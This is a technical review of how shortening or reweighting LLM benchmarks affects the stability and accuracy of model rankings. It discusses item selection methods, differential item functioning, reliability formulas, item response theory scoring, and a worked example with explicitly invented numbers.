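An 80 percent chance of a significant result requires a gap of 2.80 standard errors. An 80 percent chance of the right order requires a much smaller gap, so a lead equal to the minimum detectable difference usually won't be significant.

Yauney and colleagues used results from several hundred models on a public leaderboard. They split each benchmark into two halves, selected items from one half using the results of 300 models, and tested the selection on 50 other models. They repeated this 50 times with new splits and compared four selection methods with two kinds of random choice. Two of the methods come from earlier work:

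- Anchor Points groups items on which models tend to be confident or unsure together. It keeps the central item of each group and weights it by the size of the group.
- tinyBenchmarks fits a model from item response theory, groups items with similar characteristics, and keeps the item closest to the center of each group.

With ten items, no method could reliably order models less than 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro. The limit was 3 points on MMLU, 6 on BIG-Bench Hard (a set of reasoning tasks) and 6.5 on GPQA (graduate-level science questions). Anchor Points performed best at this size, and the other methods were often far behind. On MMLU, models had to be 12.5 points apart for tinyBenchmarks to order them reliably, and 20 points apart for random items. Part of the lead of Anchor Points may come from its scoring, which averages the probabilities that a model assigns to the right answers. Scoring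 ten answers as right or wrong leaves many models tied, and a tie counts as a failure to order the pair.

Selecting more items did little to improve Anchor Points. On MMLU-Pro its minimum detectable difference was 3.5 points with ten items, 4.1 with 50 and 3.6 with 100. With 1,000 items it was the worst method. Almost half of its groups then contained a single item, while the largest tenth held half of all the items, so a few selected items represented a large part of the benchmark.

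With about 250 or more items, random selection was about as good as the other methods. A designer who can include a few hundred items therefore gains little from a selection algorithm, at least for reproducing the full benchmark's ranking. Using more models to guide the selection helped less than adding a few items.

Models of similar size are harder to separate. Yauney and colleagues compared 32 models with 8 billion parameters, most of which scored between 27 and 40 percent on MMLU-Pro. With 25 items, every method had a minimum detectable difference (the smallest gap it orders correctly at least 80 percent of the time) of at least 5 points, and 51 percent of the pairs were no more than 5 points apart. Their conclusion that the short test is unlikely to preserve the order of these pairs is too strong, because falling below the threshold means only that the chance of a correct ordering is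 less than 80 percent. The best ten-item test ordered models 2 points apart correctly up to 65 percent of the time, so far fewer than 51 percent of the pairs would be reversed, though a reader couldn't tell which ones. With 1,000 items, the minimum detectable difference fell to 2 points for most methods, and 21 percent of pairs were still within it.

The same calculation explains why short tests often identify the best model but misorder the models in the middle of the ranking. With 25 items, two-thirds of the leading model's gaps to other models exceeded the threshold, compared with a third for a model in the middle.

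Yauney and colleagues also compared the short tests with the unused half of each benchmark, so that both the models and the items were new. When they selected items from the whole benchmark, the minimum detectable difference rose by at most 0.5 points. When they selected within each subject, it rose on MMLU-Pro by 1.07 to 1.12 points for three of the methods, 0.37 for Anchor Points and 1.18 for random selection, which can't overfit. The increase therefore reflects sampling error in the new half of the benchmark, and there is no sign that the selection methods overfitted.

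The models were held out less strictly. A random split of a leaderboard can put two versions of one model on opposite sides, so the result doesn't show how well the selected items would rank a new kind of model.

*MetaEval*, by Wang, Wu and colleagues, makes a stronger claim for selection. The study used 80 percent of 213 models to estimate how well each item discriminates and tested those estimates on the rest. It reports that highly discriminating items matched the full ranking more closely, and that 2.5 percent of MMLU-Pro, or about 300 items, predicted full scores with an average error of 1.2 percent. If that means percentage points, it is about half the error that 300 random items would give. This is compatible with the finding that random choice is competitive from about 250 items, because an error of about 1 point in each predicted score can easily reverse the order of two models that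 are 1 point apart.

### Near-ties on a different half of the benchmark

Items selected for a purpose other than matching the full ranking can still agree closely with it overall. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, selected items that don't favor any model family. Differential item functioning (DIF) is a term from exam research for when an item is easier for one group than for another group of equal ability. For example, an item has DIF if Qwen models get it right more often than equally able Llama models.

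They used results from five benchmarks and up to 5,000 models for each, and they sorted the models into five families by name. Their procedure had six steps:

1. Split the models into two halves, keeping all models from the same uploader in the same half.
2. In one half, fit a statistical model that gives each language model several abilities and predicts its answers without using its family.
3. For each item, estimate how far each family's results depart from these predictions. The difference between the most and least favored families is the item's DIF.
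4. Group the items by subject and by up to four levels of easiness, and keep the half of each group with the lowest DIF. Weight these items so that each group counts as much as it did on the full benchmark. If ten of 20 items remain, each counts twice.
5. Use the selected items to rank models from the other half.
6. Swap the halves and repeat.

As a baseline, they drew 1,000 random selections with the same number of items from each group and the same weights. They then looked at pairs of models from different families and different uploaders that scored within 1 point of each other on the full benchmark. The table shows how often the models in these pairs changed order.

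| Benchmark | Items | Tau with the full ranking | Near-tied pairs | Reversed by low-DIF items | Reversed by random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 0.924 | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 5,761 | 0.915 | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.930 | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.948 | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 0.900 | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

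Tau can exceed 0.9 despite these reversals because near-ties are a small share of all pairs. On MMLU-Pro, the study split 204 models into two halves and ranked each half, which gives roughly 10,300 pairs. Reversing 47.1 percent of the 308 near-ties lowers tau by only about 0.03.

Random selections reversed a third of the near-ties on WinoGrande because the benchmark is small. If two models disagree on 30 percent of its 1,267 items, the standard error of their gap is about 1.5 points, so a gap below 1 point is mostly noise. Low-DIF items did no worse than random ones on WinoGrande, but on the four larger benchmarks the share of near-ties they reversed was 17 to 29 percentage points higher.

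DIF explains only part of this excess. Items that favor one family over another should have little effect on near-tied models from the same family, but low-DIF items still reversed about 10 percentage points more of those pairs than random items did. The excess was 6.7 to 18.0 points larger for pairs from different families. It was still 14 to 24 points when Zheng and Yang compared the low-DIF items with random selections that discriminated equally well. Fitting the abilities a different way gave an excess of 7.5 to 23.1 points. On MMLU, the excess fell from 24.4 points to 9.2, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the statistical model.

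The reversals also extended beyond near-ties. Low-DIF items reversed the order of 23.6 percent of model pairs up to 5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, compared with 4.5 percent for random items.

We don't know what makes an item favor a model family. Estimates from the two halves of the models had correlations of 0.31 to 0.59, so the pattern was repeatable. But when two language models compared 250 items that had high differential item functioning (DIF) with 250 similar items, without knowing which were which, they found no consistent difference in content. No family gained from the low-DIF items on every benchmark.

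These results don't show that the low-DIF ranking is more accurate. An item can favor a family because of a leaked answer or because that family is better at the skill the item tests. Zheng and Yang state that their selection is not a better measure and does not justify removing items. The study held out models by uploader, which is stricter than a random split, but one uploader can publish a modified version of another's model. When the researchers excluded models whose names suggested such a modification, the excess on the four larger benchmarks was still 18 to 28 points. The reference ranking included the selected items, so the study did not hold out any items.

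### Items that flip under another evaluation setup

A selection can also overfit the evaluation setup. Designers normally measure discrimination under one prompt format and one scoring method, but other evaluators may then use the selected items with different ones. Parupudi tested this with held-out setups. He measured each item's discrimination under a reference setup, with lettered options in their original order and the model writing out its choice. He then checked whether each model's result on the item changed under any of 25 other setups. The setups combined four prompt formats with six option orders, plus two that compared the likelihood of whole answers.

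Discrimination had a correlation of 0.28 (95 percent interval 0.25 to 0.30) with flipping, the tendency of a result to change between setups. Some of this link is built in, because an item that every model gets right under every setup can neither discriminate nor flip. The 100 most discriminating items also produced slightly more possible winners than 100 random ones.

Parupudi repeated the analysis with eight random seeds, which affect the choice of random items and how ties at the cut-off are broken. The discriminating items produced slightly more winners every time, averaging between 5.59 and 5.72, compared with between 4.80 and 5.08 for the random items. He still puts more weight on the correlation, because it doesn't depend on how ties are broken.

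The setup affected rankings more than any of these item selections did. The tau between the reference ranking and the ranking under another setup averaged 0.42, so an average of 29 percent of model pairs changed order. In the study of low-DIF items, only 2.5 to 4.2 percent of pairs of models from different families changed order. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is large. The model gemma4-31b came first under all 12 setups that used plain or parenthesized letters in a standard prompt, and qwen3-14b came first under all six that used digits.

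Discriminating items can therefore match the full ranking well, as Wang and colleagues found, and still be a poor choice for evaluators who use another setup. Testing on held-out models or items can't reveal this problem if the setup stays the same.

A single unusual setup is enough to count an item as flipping for a model, which is why even the average item flips for most models. Answers that the scoring program couldn't read counted as wrong, so some flips may come from models ignoring the requested format rather than changing their answers.

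TruthfulQA, one of the four benchmarks, was flawed because the correct answer was always the first option under the reference setup. Without its 679 items, the correlation between discrimination and flipping rises to 0.32, and the number of models that come first on the full set falls from four to three.

The discrimination figures come from the same 12 models that Parupudi then ranked, so the study held out no models. All 12 had open weights and between 3 and 70 billion parameters, and all the items were four-option multiple-choice questions. The results don't show whether discriminating items are also less stable in coding or agent benchmarks, where the setup involves different choices, such as which tools and computing resources the model gets.

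## Gaining stability while keeping the ranking

### More items from the same source

Adding items from the same source makes a ranking more stable without favoring any model. Two close models may still swap places, because their original order may have been due to chance, but the longer test gives a better estimate of how they would do on the source as a whole. Writing the items and running every model on them takes time and money.

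Exam researchers predict the gain with the Spearman–Brown formula. It starts from a test's reliability, ρ, which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between test-takers. For a test K times as long,

new reliability = Kρ/(1 + (K − 1)ρ)

Making a test K times longer multiplies the ratio of real variance to error variance by K. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a 50-item benchmark with a reliability of 0.80, which is a ratio of 4 to 1. Doubling the benchmark to 100 items raises the ratio to 8 to 1 and the reliability to 0.89. Doubling it again to 200 items raises them to 16 to 1 and 0.94.

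The formula assumes that the new items measure the same thing as the old ones, and equally well. Real tests seem to gain less reliability from added items. Lee (2026), in *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?*, calculated the reliability of 889 sets of human answers to exams, symptom checklists, and personality and attitude questionnaires. Across these datasets, doubling the number of items multiplied the unreliability (1 minus the reliability) by about 0.77 to 0.79, depending on the definition of reliability. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts a factor of 0.56 for a test with a reliability of 0.80, so the observed reduction was roughly half the predicted one. Raising reliability from 0.80 to 0.90 takes 2.25 times as many items according to the formula, but six to eight times as many at the rate Lee found.

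Lee doesn't treat this as a refutation, because the study compares different tests rather than shorter and longer versions of the same test. Longer tests may cover more varied material. A benchmark that grows through the same collection process should come closer to the formula. Adding paraphrases will make it fall short, because they add little information, and adding new subjects will also change what the ranking measures.

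### Planning a test from its variance components

Extra items reduce only the noise that comes from items, so it helps to measure the sources of noise before adding any. Models X and Y scored 62 and 68 on the same 100 items, and the variance of their scores, as proportions, is 0.0018. Sampling error alone would produce about 0.0015 (half the squared standard error of the gap), which leaves 0.0003 for a real difference. The estimated reliability is 0.0003/0.0018, or 0.17, and the Spearman–Brown formula then gives about 2,000 items for a reliability of 0.80. Two models are far too few for a trustworthy estimate, but the same calculation works with more models.

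When judges score the answers, there are more sources of noise. The planning formula in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* chapter, with letters in place of its symbols, is

reliability = M/(M + MI/i + MJ/j + E/(i × j))

for i items and j judges. M is the variance between models. MI is the variance that arises because particular models do unusually well on particular items, MJ is the variance that arises because particular judges favor particular models, and E is everything else. The difficulty of the items and the overall strictness of the judges don't appear, because every model faces the same items and judges. An analyst estimates the four variances from a pilot and then tries out designs. Suppose that M is 4, MI is 60, MJ is 1 and E is 40.

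| Items | Judges | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.80 |

The second and third designs need the same number of judgments, but adding a second judge helps more than adding 100 items. Adding items cannot raise a single-judge design above 0.80, because MJ is divided only by the number of judges.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured this ceiling with 350,000 judgments, in which AI judges scored answers from about 40 systems on a scale of 0 to 5. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversation questions, the ceiling for one judge was 0.60 when the panel had nine judges, including a deliberately weak one, and 0.798 when it had only the six current models. On AlpacaEval 2, a similar test, one judge needed 153 items to match two judges with 30. The smallest difference that one judge could detect was 0.41 to 1.24 points,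 depending on the test, while the median of the improvements Anand collected from published papers was 0.28 points.

Changing the scoring procedure can help more than adding items or judges. When the judges compared two answers side by side instead of scoring each one, the ceiling rose to 0.986. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so each pair needs to be judged in both orders. Changing the scoring procedure can also change the ranking.

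Human judges can limit reliability even more. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three people rated the emojis that language models chose for 290 sentences. The reliability was 0.34. Adding more sentences could not have raised it to 0.80, but using 27 raters would have. Leaving out one rater changed which model ranked first in two of three cases.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small pilot that varies whatever will vary in real use, such as the wording of the prompt. The pilot has to generate a new answer for each repeated request. In Anand's study, the service that passed requests to the judges at first returned stored answers for 99.8 percent of repeated requests, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

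### Keeping the mix of subjects and difficulty

A shorter test can change a ranking by containing a larger share of items on the subject in which one model is strong. Suppose 60 of the 100 items that X and Y answered were on algebra and 40 were on geometry.

| | Algebra (60 items) | Geometry (40 items) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X right** | 48 | 14 | 62 |
| **Y right** | 42 | 26 | 68 |

If a designer randomly keeps 30 algebra items and 20 geometry items, Y should still lead by about 6 points. If the designer instead keeps 40 algebra items and 10 geometry items because the algebra items discriminate better, X should lead by 71 percent to 69, though no item is unfair. A model's score is the average of its subject results, weighted by each subject's share of the items. If the shares stay fixed, only the choice of items within a subject can change the gap. The same argument applies to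 difficulty, since some models do relatively better on hard items.

Weights can also restore the original mix. In the 40-and-10 selection, each algebra item would count 60/40, or 1.5 times, and each geometry item 40/10, or 4 times. This makes the score less precise, because so much depends on the ten geometry items. The 50 weighted items carry about as much information as 40 equally weighted ones.

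*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), a study of a company's AI agent, sorts the questions by difficulty, cuts the list into equal strata, and keeps the middle question of each. It weights each question by its stratum's share of the benchmark. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), a coding benchmark, has a short version with ten tasks from each of eight groups of programming languages. Within each group, two tasks come from each of the easiest and hardest quarters and three from each of the two middle quarters. A search then swaps tasks within quarters to bring the short version's results closer to the full benchmark's. The part of the search that protects the ranking considers only pairs of systems whose full scores differ by more than 5 points, so it does not protect the order of closer pairs.

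Kelly and colleagues combined fixed quotas with selection of the most discriminating questions when they chose the public sample of *Humanity's First Exam*. They grouped the 136 original questions by category and difficulty, kept the fifth of each group with the steepest slopes, and added three variants of each question kept. The resulting 112 questions had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.97 with the full set. The full set contains the sample, so some of this agreement is automatic.

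An overall ranking can also stay nearly the same when the mix of subjects changes a lot. Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs*, dropped items whose texts were close in meaning to others. On MMLU-Pro, one such selection cut the share of mathematics questions from 12.5 to 6.4 percent and raised the share of biology questions from 5.9 to 11.7 percent. Mild versions of the method dropped 64 to 82 percent of the items on four benchmarks, and their rankings of 66 models had Spearman correlations of 0.97 to 0.98 with the full rankings. Random sets of the same size matched the full rankings slightly better on average.

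Harsher versions lowered the correlation to between 0.67 and 0.81. The selection usually remained repeatable, meaning that a new random seed gave nearly the same ranking. On IFEval, 15.4 percent of the configurations were repeatable but had a correlation below 0.70 with the full ranking. This repeatability shows only that the procedure keeps choosing similar items.

Quotas limit changes in the ranking but don't prevent them. Zheng and Yang selected low-DIF items that kept the original mix of subjects and difficulty, but on the four larger benchmarks these items still reversed far more near-tied pairs than random items with the same mix did. If agreement with the full ranking matters most, the safest choice is to pick items at random within the quotas, though this gives up the extra stability of discriminating items.

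### Scoring by estimated ability

Designers can also keep every item and change the scoring. They can estimate each model's ability with item response theory, which reduces noise by giving less weight to items that hardly separate strong models from weak ones (those with flatter slopes).

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* with a system called ATLAS, using leaderboard results for more than 3,000 models. They split each benchmark at random into two halves and ranked the models on each half, once by accuracy and once by ability. The table shows the average Spearman correlation between the halves over ten splits. The last column uses the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate how much longer the test would need to be for the accuracy ranking to be as consistent as the ability ranking. This estimate is rough because the formula describes scores, not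 ranks.

| Benchmark | Accuracy | Ability | Equivalent lengthening |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 0.943 | 0.981 | 3.1 times |
| TruthfulQA | 0.981 | 0.992 | 2.4 times |
| GSM8K | 0.985 | 0.993 | 2.2 times |
| ARC | 0.968 | 0.977 | 1.4 times |
| HellaSwag | 0.994 | 0.996 | 1.5 times |

The gain was largest on WinoGrande, where accuracy was least stable. The comparison probably overstates the advantage of ability a little, because the halves are not fully independent. ATLAS calibrates all of a benchmark's items with the same models and puts them on one scale. Ability rankings also agreed better than accuracy rankings across related tests. The correlation between GSM8K and the elementary mathematics questions in MMLU rose from 0.504 to 0.738, and that between MMLU's college and high school chemistry questions rose from 0.439 to 0.904. Shared calibration within one benchmark can't easily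 explain this, although a score that reflects general strength more would agree better with almost any other test.

The main objection to reweighting items is that it can change the ranking, just as removing items can. Model X got 12 items right that model Y missed, and Y got 18 right that X missed. If X's 12 items had twice the slope of Y's 18, they would count for 24 against 18, and X would have the higher ability despite six fewer right answers. In the ATLAS study, 23 percent of models on GSM8K and 31 percent on HellaSwag moved more than ten places when ranked by ability instead of accuracy. Two models that both scored 83.3 percent on WinoGrande had abilities of 1.2 and 0.6, because the first did better on hard items and the second on easy ones. A buyer whose tasks are mostly easy might reasonably prefer the second.

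Rankings changed much less on safety tests. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, found Spearman correlations of at least 0.97 between ability and the share of safe responses on six benchmarks. They also note that ability separates models whose plain scores are close together. On Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 adversarial conversations, 67 of 77 models scored above 95 percent, but their abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Near the top, this separation rests on very little evidence, since a model that scores 99.9 percent has failed only one item.

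ATLAS can also convert ability back into an estimate of accuracy on the full benchmark. This restores the original meaning of the score, but the estimate is imprecise. With 70 items on WinoGrande, it was off by 4.8 points on average, compared with 4.9 when the same conversion used 100 random items. By the standard error formula, plain accuracy on 100 random items would be off by only about 3 to 4 points. ATLAS saves items by giving each model the questions that are most informative about it, so two models share only 11 to 23 percent of their items on average. A comparison between them therefore loses most of the benefit of paired differences and depends on the estimated slopes and difficulties of the items. Those estimates can also become outdated. When the researchers calibrated the ARC items only on models from before May 2024, the average error in the abilities of later models was 0.126,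 compared with 0.084 for a random split of models.

*DualEval*, which fits benchmark results together with scores for open-ended "arena" answers, shows the trade-off even more clearly. Li, Huang and colleagues report that it reduces the variance of the ranking by 30 to 60 percent. The baseline is an item response model fitted to the benchmark results alone, not plain accuracy, and part of the reduction comes from the added arena data. The table compares both models with a ranking based only on the arena data. That ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise wins into a ranking. Results are for coding, mathematics and miscellaneous knowledge, in that order.

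| Data used | Median width of the 95% rank interval, in places | Correlation with the benchmark-only ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks only | 3, 3, 4.5 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Both (*DualEval*) | 2, 3, 3 | 0.96, 0.99, 0.89 |
| Arena only | 1, 2, 1 | 0.77, 0.57, 0.70 |

The arena-only ranking is the steadiest and agrees least with the benchmarks. *DualEval* narrows the rank intervals only modestly, and not at all in mathematics. The arena-only ranking also depends heavily on the model that scores the answers. With a different scoring model, its correlation with public arena rankings fell from 0.85 to 0.51 in coding and from 0.87 to 0.25 in miscellaneous knowledge. Resampling the questions can't reveal this dependence, because the same model scores every draw.

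### Removing items only after an independent check

Disagreement between models is a good reason to inspect an item, but not to delete it. Most of the items Land and Bikel flagged were faulty, but in the sample Saxena and colleagues reviewed, the larger model was usually just wrong.

*DualEval* flags results that differ sharply from what a model's ability predicts, but a flagged result can be sound. GPT-4.1, ranked 16th of 18 models, solved a number puzzle despite a fitted chance of only 4 percent, which put the result 4.8 standard deviations above expectation. The fitted model has no allowance for guessing, however, and the puzzle had four options. Measured against the 25 percent chance that a blind guess would succeed, the result is only 1.7 standard deviations above expectation. Li, Huang and colleagues therefore call such results candidates and suggest checking them with reworded versions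 of the questions.

A fair check also covers items that didn't look suspicious. Suppose the answer key is wrong on one in six of the 30 items on which X and Y disagree. A designer who expects X to be stronger and checks only the 18 items that Y alone got right will drop three of them, cutting Y's lead from 18–12 to 15–12. Checking all 30 would also remove two that X alone got right, leaving 15–10. Checking every item in a large benchmark may be impractical, but reviewers can check a random sample of unflagged items alongside the flagged ones. They should see the question and the answer key but not which models succeeded.

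If an item's answer key is wrong, the designer can correct it and rescore every model, which keeps the item and preserves the mix of subjects. The designer has to remove questions with no defensible answer. Either step may change the ranking, as it did for DeepSeek-R1 on GSM8K, and the corrected full benchmark then becomes the reference for any shorter version. If the only aim is to rank a given set of models by accuracy, the designer needs no check before removing items that all of those models get right or all get wrong, because removing them doesn't change the order.

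### A worked report

Suppose a designer shortens a 2,000-item benchmark to 400 items by choosing the steepest items within each subject and difficulty group, keeping the mix of groups unchanged. The designer selects the items using one set of models and tests them on 20 newer models from other developers, which gives 190 pairs of models. For comparison, the designer draws 1,000 random sets of 400 items with the same mix. The numbers are invented. In the middle column, the range in brackets contains 95 percent of the random sets.

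| | Selected 400 items | Random sets of 400 items | All 2,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tau between disjoint halves | 0.81 | 0.76 (0.72 to 0.80) | 0.89 |
| Tau with the full ranking | 0.87 | 0.89 (0.83 to 0.94) | 1 |
| Pairs in a different order from the full ranking | 12 | 10 (6 to 16) | 0 |
| Pairs left tied | 44 | 55 (49 to 61) | 26 |

In the first row, the selected set is more stable than nearly all the random ones, so the gain is unlikely to be luck. The 0.81 comes from comparing halves of only 200 items each, so it understates the stability of all 400.

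The second and third rows show how far the ranking moved. The selected set had a tau of 0.87 and reversed two more pairs than a typical random set, a difference well within the range of chance. Tau would mean little without this comparison, because every set of 400 items shares those items with the full benchmark.

Two models count as tied if the gap between their scores is less than 1.96 paired standard errors. The selection leaves 11 fewer ties than a typical random set but 18 more than the full benchmark. The report should name the 44 tied pairs, so that a reader choosing between two of those models knows this test can't show which is better.

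It should also name the 12 reversed pairs. Suppose ten are among the 44 ties. In the other two, the short test puts one model clearly ahead of another that scored higher on the full benchmark. Random sets would rarely produce such a reversal, so the designer should read the items that caused those two before publishing the set.
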